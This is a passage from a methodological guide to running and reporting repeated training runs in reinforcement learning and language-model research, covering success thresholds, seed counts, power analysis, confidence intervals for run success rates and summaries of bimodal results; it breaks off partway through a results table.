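Safety criteria need the same precision. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call an agent safe if its cost, a measure of its safety violations, is below 25 per episode at the end of training. In one comparison, on a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, all four methods ended below 25, but three had exceeded it during training.

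A study also needs a rule for handling runs that stop early. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of a legal text classifier, set one before training. After a hardware or memory error, its software repeats the same seed up to twice. After a training failure, it substitutes a new seed, so that the study always has 18 valid runs per condition. A study that reports a run success rate can also reasonably repeat a seed after a hardware error, but it should not replace a run whose training failed. If 20% of runs diverge, a researcher has to start 22 or 23 on average to get 18 that finish, and a table of those 18 would show no divergence.

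Memory errors are harder to classify because they can result from what the model has learned. For example, a language model's answers may grow longer during training until the run exceeds the available memory. A run that keeps stopping for this reason should count as a failure.

Repeating a seed can also give the researcher another score to choose from. In *Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one seed scored 4,326 in its original run, then 4,839 and 4,015 in two repeats, although all three runs had identical histories for about two million steps. The paper lists its 13 repeats separately and does not count them as extra runs.

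### How to show that the criterion came first

Readers can check that a criterion preceded the results only if it has a public date. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a plan that went online one second after its authors locked it. For *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the researchers wrote a plan before each round of training but did not put it in version control or deposit it with a timestamping service. They later published a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use the hashes to confirm that the files have not changed since then, but they have to take the researchers' word that the plans existed before training.

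Even a careful rule can have a flaw. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* chose its training tasks with a rule that excluded those the standard methods found too easy but set no lower limit on performance. The rule therefore admitted a task on which those methods barely learned, with a best score of 0.006 on a measure that reached 0.855 on another task. The researchers kept the task and disclosed the flaw, which lets readers judge its effect. Correcting the rule without saying so would have made it look better than it was.

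### Moving the threshold

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports five scores that show how much the choice of threshold can matter. The researchers trained an agent to click a filter on a job website. In an early draft, they reported no successes in 14 tries and concluded that this kind of training could not teach the click. They then repeated the training with five seeds. On recordings kept out of training, the five agents clicked correctly 0%, 24%, 76%, 81% and 86% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

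| A run succeeds if its click rate is | Successful runs | Run success rate |
|---|---|---|
| above the untrained model's 5% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| at least 50% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| at least 80% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| at least 85% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| at least 90% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The same five agents can give run success rates from 0% to 80%, depending on the threshold for success. A researcher who sets the threshold after training can therefore choose one that supports a preferred conclusion. But any threshold between 25% and 76% gives three successes, because no run falls in that gap. When outcomes are bimodal, placing the threshold between the two clusters makes the count less sensitive to the exact threshold. A researcher can use a few pilot runs to find roughly where the gap lies, as long as the reported count excludes them.

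### Keep tuning runs out of the reported results

Before the main experiment, researchers usually try several settings and keep the best. The winning score is too high on average, because the search favours lucky settings as well as good ones. If 240 settings were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score would still be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* compared 240 candidate reward functions with three seeds per task, so it uses the scores to choose among candidates rather than to estimate performance.

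Settings tuned on one set of seeds can perform much worse on new seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tested automatic tuning methods on Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum. The best settings found performed more than four times worse on five seeds that the tuning had not used. The paper recommends tuning on several seeds and reporting results from others.

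Reveron-Fonseca tuned the learning rate with three seeds and excluded those seeds from every later evaluation. The plan also specified how to choose the learning rate. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) applied the same principle to a repeat of the whole study, training 417 more runs with new seeds and no changes to the code, data, settings or criterion.

Test cases similarly need to be kept separate from development cases. *Program Distillation* (2026) reserves environment seeds from 0 upwards for development and from 10,000 upwards for testing. The test seeds determine the situations an agent meets in the test, so using more of them does not add training runs.

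### What counts as another run

Researchers have to repeat a training procedure to learn how much its results vary. More test episodes measure one model more precisely. So do more evaluation seeds, which change the random choices a fixed model makes during a test. More checkpoints show how one run developed. Analysing any of these as if they were additional training runs is called pseudo-replication.

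A "run" can mean an attempt at a task rather than a training run. In *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each main result for agents that develop machine-learning models covers "250 runs", which are ten attempts at each of 25 tasks by one fixed model. The paper states that no retraining takes place between attempts. The 250 runs therefore give an episode success rate for that model, and 250 is the wrong sample size for variation in training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) states that its unit of analysis is the retraining run, and that prompts and sampled responses never count as independent units.

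A formula shows what extra evaluations can and cannot achieve. Let B be the standard deviation between runs, W the standard deviation of repeated evaluations of one model, n the number of runs and k the number of evaluations per run. The average score then has

variance = B²/n + W²/(n × k).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. More evaluations reduce only the second term. Suppose that B and W are both 5 percentage points:

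| Runs | Evaluations per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 points |

Ten runs with one evaluation each give a better estimate than three runs with any number of evaluations. If the researcher treated the 30 evaluations in the second row as 30 independent runs, the usual calculation would give a standard error of about 1.2 points instead of 3.0.

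### Evaluation noise can be large

A fixed model's score on a short test can vary widely between evaluation runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models on mathematics problems with 20 evaluation seeds each, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. One of their tests, from the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

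The upper end of that range seems too high to be a standard deviation and may instead be the gap between high and low scores. If answers to 30 fixed problems vary independently, the standard deviation of the score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the same paper's standardised comparison, no standard deviation on this test exceeds 8.9 points.

The noise is still large enough to be mistaken for progress. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model. The base model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Three versions from a project that had reported strong gains scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and did improve significantly across tests. The researchers recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests. With ten seeds,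 a standard deviation of 5 points gives a standard error of 1.6 points. They did not retrain any model, so their results do not show how much a second DeepScaleR run would differ.

Evaluation noise also affects run success rates. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents to find a red ball in a small maze and tested each on 32 maps after every 10,000 training steps. A run counted as having "acquired" the task if it reached about 75% success at two consecutive checks. With 32 episodes, a score near 75% has a standard error of 7.7 points, so an agent near the threshold can pass or fail by chance. When Reveron-Fonseca evaluated the same saved models again, evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the pass-or-fail result. Detecting a 10-point difference between two types of agent would take about ten pairs of runs using the final success rate, but about a hundred using the pass-or-fail result.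 Running a thousand episodes per check would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

### Training noise can be larger still

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and repeated the training with three seeds. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. For a test of this size, the sampling error from the choice of questions is about 3.4 points in either direction, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that training noise was roughly twice as large. The range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or training method they had previously measured and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

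These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, so the figure does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Training noise is also much smaller in some language-model studies:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion.
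- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.3 points between three training runs and 0.2 to 1.2 points between evaluations of one model.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) attributes most of the variation between three reinforcement learning runs to evaluation. One of these runs had a different learning rate, and they also differed in which checkpoint was used, so they were not exact repeats.

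The standard deviation varies between projects and can differ between metrics within one project. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three models wrote reasoning of similar length, between 132 and 152 words, but failed to give an answer in the requested form 10%, 41% and 3% of the time. A pilot study should therefore measure the metric that the main study will report.

### How many runs are needed to see a failure

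Suppose that a share f of all runs fails. The chance that one run succeeds is 1 − f, and the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Five runs can easily miss even a common failure:

| True failure rate | Chance that five runs show no failure | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
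| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* reports five collapses across eight seeds on one task and none with the same seeds on another, Reacher. This is good evidence that Reacher is more stable, but even if 10% of Reacher runs collapsed, a set of eight runs would show no collapses 43% of the time.

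The formula works for any property of a run. If a behaviour appears in 5% of runs, a researcher who wants to show that it can occur needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How many runs are needed to compare averages

Comparing two methods requires a different calculation, called a power analysis. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to use power analysis in deep reinforcement learning. The researcher chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and estimates the standard deviation between runs, s.

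With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2s²/n). A test at the usual 5% level requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that line. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2s²/n) and solving for n gives

n per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d².

Verma applies this formula with a standard deviation of 5 points:

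| Difference to detect | Calculation | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 × 7.84 × 25/25 = 15.7 | 16 |
| 3 points | 2 × 7.84 × 25/9 = 43.6 | 44 |
| 2 points | 2 × 7.84 × 25/4 = 98.0 | 99 |

The last figure is 99 rather than 98 because 1.96 and 0.84 are rounded, and the unrounded values give slightly more than 98. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

Verma's book describes a 5-point gain with three seeds as defensible in a table's caption, but as only "suggestive" in the table itself. "Suggestive" is closer to the truth, because with three runs per method the formula gives a power of about 23% for a 5-point difference. The difference would have to be about 11 points for 80% power.

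Verma also warns that s must be the standard deviation between independent runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between evaluations of one model, gives a meaningless answer. Reducing s often takes less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a model with compressed weights varied about a third as much between seeds as the standard version, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to six or seven.

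Pairing runs by seed can help in the same way, but only if sharing a seed makes the paired runs' scores more alike. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that shared their initial weights and first experiences, so a researcher should not assume this benefit.

The calculated number of runs is only as reliable as the estimate of the standard deviation, s. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. But with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points, which means they could need as few as 3 runs per method or as many as 406.

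The formula also assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which requires more runs when a few results are extreme. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model 16 times on responses from an earlier version of the model, using random rewards. Its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 18% on average, but the best run reached 80%. A second set of 16 runs could have a very different average depending on whether it contained such a run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed.

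### How many runs are needed to compare success rates

Run success rates carry less information per run than scores, so they take more runs to compare. For true rates p and q with an average of m, a standard approximation is

n per method ≈ [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)².

For rates of 50% and 80%, m is 65%. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.32 and 0.54, and the square of their sum is 3.46. Dividing by 0.3² gives 38.4, which rounds up to 39 runs per method. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious and often used for small counts, needs about 45. With the formula above, separating 80% from 90% takes about 199 runs per method.

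Small studies can therefore establish only large differences in reliability. Bear and colleagues' 30 networks per design were more than enough to distinguish 7% from 93%, but a study of that size would often miss an improvement from 50% to 80%. Reliably finding the best of many algorithms is harder still, and can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking.

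### When three runs agree by chance

Tomilin and colleagues tested how much additional runs help by training eight methods on eight CRAX tasks with 20 seeds each and calculating 95% confidence intervals for the average score. The interval's half-width fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear.

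On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to agree, but the results varied more once the other 17 were included. The researchers could not have known this from the three-seed interval. Occasional failures make this problem likely. If 20% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time and may look very consistent.

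Tomilin and colleagues conclude that most tasks gain little from more than five seeds, and they use ten for their main results. But an interval of ±22% is still too wide to separate methods that differ by 10%. With ten seeds, the interval was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near ±30% even with 20 seeds, because agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

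### Keep to the planned number

Checking the results partway through and adding runs if the difference is almost significant raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tests after each fifth of the planned runs, stopping at the first significant result, the risk rises from 5% to about 14%. *TypedCSIP* therefore fixed 18 seeds per condition and ruled out adding more.

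Researchers can still respond to early results if they report those results separately from the planned test. Reveron-Fonseca added a new type of agent after looking at 46 of 80 runs and labelled the new agent's results exploratory.

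## Report the run success rate and the full spread of results

When the planned runs have finished, the researcher has one score per run and must decide how to summarise them. Suppose ten runs of one procedure end with these scores out of 100:

95, 95, 95, 95, 95, 95, 95, 5, 5, 5

Before training, the researcher defined a successful run as one that scores at least 50. Papers often report such results only as a mean and standard deviation, which here would be 68 ± 43, even though no run scored close to 68.

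The standard deviation does little to correct the impression. A reader who takes 68 ± 43 as the usual range of outcomes gets 25 to 111, which includes impossible scores and leaves out all three failures. The range leaves out the failures whenever the scores form two tight clusters and fewer than half of the runs fail. If the clusters are a distance D apart and a share f of runs fails, the mean is (1 − f) × D above the failures, and the standard deviation is about √(f(1 − f)) × D. The standard deviation is larger than the mean's distance from the failures only if f is above one half.

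A standard deviation of 43 is still a warning sign on this scale, because ten scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 68 cannot have a standard deviation above 49. But many tasks have no maximum score, and even here readers can't tell from the mean and standard deviation how many runs failed. It is clearer to write that seven of ten runs succeeded, that the successful runs scored 95 and that the failed runs scored 5. Readers can still calculate the mean from these numbers.

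### A confidence interval for the run success rate

Seven successes in ten runs give an estimated run success rate of 70%, but another ten runs might easily produce five successes or nine. Researchers can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

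The Wilson interval is a good default for small samples. With an observed share p, n runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)).

For p = 0.7 and n = 10, the centre is 0.892/1.384 = 64.4% and the half-width is 1.416 × 0.175 = 24.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

The centre is below 70% because the formula pulls the estimate towards one half. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains this as adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes. Seven successes in ten runs become nine in 14, or 64%. With hundreds of runs, four extra observations would make almost no difference.

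Other methods give somewhat different intervals for the same data:

| Method | 95% interval for 7 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) | 42% to 98% |
| Wilson | 40% to 89% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 35% to 93% |
| Bayesian, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 39% to 89% |

The normal approximation is the usual textbook formula, but it works badly with few observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations each. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If every observation is a success, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than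 necessary. The paper recommends the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Its observations were answers to test questions, but the calculation is the same for training runs.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that these intervals require independent cases and a fixed denominator. Extra checkpoints from the same run therefore do not count as separate cases, and failed runs stay in the denominator.

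### When every run succeeds

If n independent runs all succeed, the lowest true run success rate p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore

p = 0.05^(1/n).

If all five runs succeed, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/5) = 55%. A procedure that fails almost half the time could still succeed in all five. The same bound applies to any other property seen in all five runs, such as the path channels found in five of five Sokoban networks.

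If an event never occurs in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and the 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The approximation is poor for five runs but good from about 30.

| Runs, all successful | Exact lower bound for the run success rate | Rule of three, 1 − 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
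| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 97% |

The Wilson interval gives similar results. When all runs succeed, its lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), which is 57% for five runs and 72% for ten. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this limit resembles the rule of three. The limits differ slightly from the exact bounds, partly because the Wilson interval is two-sided, so a report should state which method it used.

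### What each summary is for

Much of the current practice in reporting reinforcement learning results comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). At the time, papers typically trained an algorithm three to ten times on each of many tasks and published a single average or median without any measure of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from these to see what a typical paper might have reported.

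The medians varied so much that some published values were far above or below what the algorithm would achieve on average. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although its published score was lower. Estimating the median precisely took about 50 to 100 runs per game, more than most research groups can do. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended summaries that make better use of a few runs. The table applies three of them to the ten-run example, together with the run success rate and two measures of spread.

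| Summary | Question it answers | Ten-run example |
|---|---|---|
| Run success rate with an interval | How likely is a new run to succeed? | 70% (40% to 89%) |
| Mean with a confidence interval | What would the average be over very many runs? | 68 (41 to 95) |
| Interquartile mean | How well does the middle half of runs perform? | 80 |
| Performance profile | What share of runs exceeds each possible score? | 70% for any score from 5 to just below 95 |
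| Percentile range | How far apart are poor and good runs? | 5 to 95 |
| Tolerance interval | Which range will contain most future runs? | Needs more runs |

#### Confidence interval of the mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating this interval with the bootstrap. A computer draws ten scores at random from the ten observed, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. In the example, most draws contain between four and ten successes, so most of the means fall between 41 and 95.

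When a benchmark has many tasks, the bootstrap resamples runs separately within each task and then combines them. In the Atari experiment, this method gave good confidence intervals with ten runs per game but intervals that were too narrow with three. Agarwal and colleagues consider the bootstrap less useful on a single task with few runs, because a few scores poorly represent all possible runs.

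This interval measures the precision of the estimated mean, not how much the runs vary. With 1,000 runs and the same 70% success rate, it would shrink to about 65 to 71, even though 30% of runs would still fail.

#### Interquartile mean

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, three of ten runs might fail and score 5 while the other seven score 95. With ten runs, a common convention is to drop two scores from each end, which leaves one 5 and five 95s, for a mean of 80. If only two runs had failed, both would be dropped and the interquartile mean would be 95, the same as for a procedure that never fails.

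Agarwal and colleagues had good reason to recommend the interquartile mean. They combined scores from many games, and a few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean limits their influence and needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision. But it discards the lowest-scoring runs, which are the most relevant ones for measuring how often training fails.

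The effect is strongest with few runs. In *Beyond Success Rates*, a study of how sensitive several algorithms are to their settings, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained every setting with five seeds and averaged the middle three results. By this measure, 59% of the settings tried for one algorithm, QRL, reached at least 90% of the best setting's performance on a maze task. A setting that failed in one run of five could score as well as one that never failed, so the 59% describes typical performance rather than reliability.

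Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, which does count failures. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. With a target of 90, the three failed runs each fall short by 85 points and the others by nothing, so the gap is 25.5.

#### Performance profile

A performance profile plots, for each score, the share of runs that scored higher. In the example, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 70% at a score of 5 and stays there until it falls to zero at 95. The flat stretch shows the gap between the two clusters. Readers who disagree with the threshold of 50 can use the curve to find the run success rate at a different threshold.

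A profile that combines several tasks doesn't show how failures are distributed among them. If 30% of all runs fail, the failures could be spread evenly across tasks, or every run on the hardest 30% of tasks could fail while the rest succeed. Claims about the reliability of training therefore need a separate profile or success count for each task.

#### Percentile range and tolerance interval

A percentile range gives two points in the observed scores, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. With ten runs, these are close to the lowest and highest scores. Reporting the range can change a comparison. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to reach goals on a small grid, with 20 seeds per method. Two ways of choosing practice goals gave mean success rates of 44% and 46%, both with a standard deviation of 13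 points. But individual agents ranged from 26% to 67% with one method and from 15% to 70% with the other. The lowest score comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that the second method has worse failures.

A tolerance interval is meant to contain a stated share of all future runs with a stated confidence. Suppose a researcher uses the range from the lowest to the highest of n scores. The confidence that this range contains at least a share b of all possible runs is

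1 − n × bⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1) × bⁿ.

With ten runs, a researcher can be only 26% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest result covers at least 90% of the distribution of possible results. Reaching 95% confidence would take 46 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals such as this one for showing variation between runs. They suit questions about what a future run might do, but small studies rarely have enough runs to produce a useful one.

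### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

The ten-run example is deliberately extreme. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) studied how often real results depart from the normal distribution that many readers assume when they see a standard deviation. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, mostly involving robots, and changed only the seed between runs. A run's score was its average reward per episode over the whole of training, so a run that learned late scored lower than one that learned early.

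Tanaka and Mahmood tested the results for each combination of algorithm and task for normality. They used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the distributions passed. Tanaka and Mahmood describe the distributions as roughly normal, lopsided with one peak, or bimodal, so those that failed were not all bimodal. With 100 runs, the test can also detect departures from normality too small to matter. The result is therefore good evidence against assuming a normal distribution, but it does not show how often runs split into successes and failures.

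The pendulum-swingup task, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, closely resembles the ten-run example. About 30% of PPO runs failed and scored close to zero, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include them. The usual learning curve, which plots the mean at each moment of training with a shaded band around it, did not match the curve of any individual run.

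#### The proposed measure

Tanaka and Mahmood propose to measure variation by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a percentage of the task's full range of scores:

min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score).

IPR stands for interpercentile range. The ten-run example has a value of (95 − 5)/100 = 90%. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5% as a reasonable level because none of their supervised learning experiments exceeded it. For learning curves, they draw every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so each highlighted line is a real run.

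They also compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms that plan with a learned model of the task. The table gives averages over tasks, as percentages of the possible range:

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (48 tasks) | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Median (48 tasks) | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 95th percentile (48 tasks) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
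| Min-max IPR-90 (21 tasks) | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC2 has a slightly higher median than TD-MPC, but its runs vary more. Even TD-MPC is well above the suggested 5%. The last row covers only 21 tasks because Tanaka and Mahmood left out tasks on which any of the algorithms failed almost completely. When every run fails, the scores are close together, so a small spread shows that an algorithm is reliable only if its scores are also high. On 17 of the 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

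The measure can also change abruptly or not at all as the number of failures changes, so it cannot replace the run success rate. Suppose that successful runs score 95 and failed runs score 5. With four failures in 100 runs, both percentiles fall among the successes and the measure is zero. With either six or 50 failures, it is 90%.

Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the 90% figure has no theoretical basis and that the 5th and 95th percentiles are hard to estimate from a few runs, which limits the measure's use for large language models. They argue that the measure still describes five runs more faithfully than a standard deviation, and recommend using it alongside other statistics.

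Tanaka and Mahmood used the measure to test a remedy for unstable training that Bjorck and colleagues had also used, limiting the size of the network's internal signals. The remedy reduced the variation between PPO runs, but the variation between SAC runs mostly stayed the same or grew. They also checked how the median changed, because the spread can shrink when all runs become equally bad.

### Averages can rise for two different reasons

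The supervised models in Tanaka and Mahmood's study varied little, but the researchers tested them on data similar to their training data. Supervised models can differ much more on unfamiliar problems. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the seed. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

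Zhao and colleagues wanted to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Researchers usually train one model of each size. When outcomes are bimodal, that model may come from the lower cluster at one size and the upper cluster at the next, which looks like a breakthrough. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds per size, one seed produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line, with the same data and settings.

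To see what was changing, they counted a run as successful if it reached 20% accuracy, then tracked the share of successful runs, P(S), and the average accuracy of those runs, E[X given S]. Both mostly rose gradually with size, even though the most common outcome changed abruptly. The main exception to this gradual rise was the step from two to three layers, where successful runs suddenly became possible.

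The success rate and the average among successful runs can also move in opposite directions. In the counting task, the average among successful runs rose steadily as the networks became wider, but the overall average fell before it rose, because a smaller share of runs succeeded. In an invented example, successful runs improve from 90% to 95% accuracy while their share drops from 80% to 60%. If failed runs score zero, the overall average falls from 72% to 57%. Someone who sees only the overall average would conclude that wider networks are worse at counting, when in fact fewer of them learn to count.

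#### Eighty versions of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, randomized the weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training it. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

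When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. Success here mainly meant learning the answer format. The 80 models also shared most of their starting weights, so they probably varied less than models trained from scratch would.

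The clusters could have been an artifact of measuring accuracy, because small differences between models can produce large differences in score when an answer counts only if it is completely correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore also examined the models' loss, a continuous measure of how much probability they give to the correct answer, and still found two clusters. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave p < 0.001 for the 10% mixture. The distribution of loss on the training data had a single peak, so it did not show that the models had split into two groups.

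The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format consistently from the 10% mixture. It is unclear how many runs this result is based on, because the paper gives 80 per mixture in its main text and 20 in an appendix.

A significant dip test is evidence of more than one peak, but it does not locate the gap between them. With only five or ten runs, the test has little power, and plotting every score is more informative. The plot also helps researchers decide whether a run success rate is a sensible summary. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, on English grammar, nearly all three-layer models scored around 70%, while six-layer models mostly scored 100% or 0%. The average describes the three-layer models well, and splitting them into successes and failures would be arbitrary. The run success rate is much more useful for the six-layer models.

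### Comparing two methods

Suppose the ten runs in the example come from method A, and ten runs of method B score 86, 87, 88, 89, 90, 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94. All of B's runs succeed, but they all score lower than A's successful runs.

B's mean is 90, which is 22 points higher than A's. Raising the run success rate from 70% to 100% would add 0.3 × (95 − 5) = 27 points if successful runs still scored 95, but B's successful runs average 90, which takes away 5 points. B's whole advantage therefore comes from its higher success rate, and a paper that reported only successful runs would rank A first.

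Ten runs per method are not enough to establish that B is more reliable. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the methods were equally reliable. In that case, the three failures would fall at random among the 20 runs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three runs out of 20, and 120 of them contain only A's runs, so the chance that all three failures belong to A is 120/1,140, or 10.5%. An equally extreme result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.21.

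| Successes, A against B | Two-sided Fisher p-value |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 against 10 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 6 of 10 against 10 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 5 of 10 against 10 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 14 of 20 against 20 of 20 | 0.02 |

With ten runs each, A would have to fail at least five times to differ significantly from a perfect record at the usual 5% level. With 20 runs each, the same success rates would differ significantly, as the last row shows.

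A p-value of 0.21 is also not evidence that the methods are equally reliable. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues advise against dividing results into significant and non-significant, and recommend reporting the size of the difference with an interval. Bowyer and colleagues add that Fisher's test is too conservative for small samples and suggest a Bayesian comparison. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% probability that B has the higher run success rate. The 95% interval for the difference extends from about 4 percentage points in A's favour to 55 in B's. The evidence favours B, but a few more runs could change that conclusion.

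Agarwal and colleagues' probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, favors A. B wins only when A fails, so B's probability of improvement is 30%, even though its mean is 22 points higher. Because this measure ignores the size of each win, it would be a poor guide for someone who can do only one run and needs it to work. But someone who can repeat training until it succeeds might reasonably prefer A.

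The bootstrap confidence interval for B's mean, 88.5 to 91.5, doesn't account for possible failures, because the bootstrap only resamples observed scores and none of B's ten runs failed. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true run success rate of 74%. If the other 26% of runs scored 5, B's true mean would be about 68, the same as A's observed mean. A report should therefore also include the confidence interval for the run success rate, which shows how common failures could be.

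### A model results table

The table below lists the score of every run for both methods, so readers can check the summaries or calculate their own. Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the results of all runs. If there are too many scores to print, a plot with one point per run and a downloadable file serve the same purpose.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 10 | 10 |
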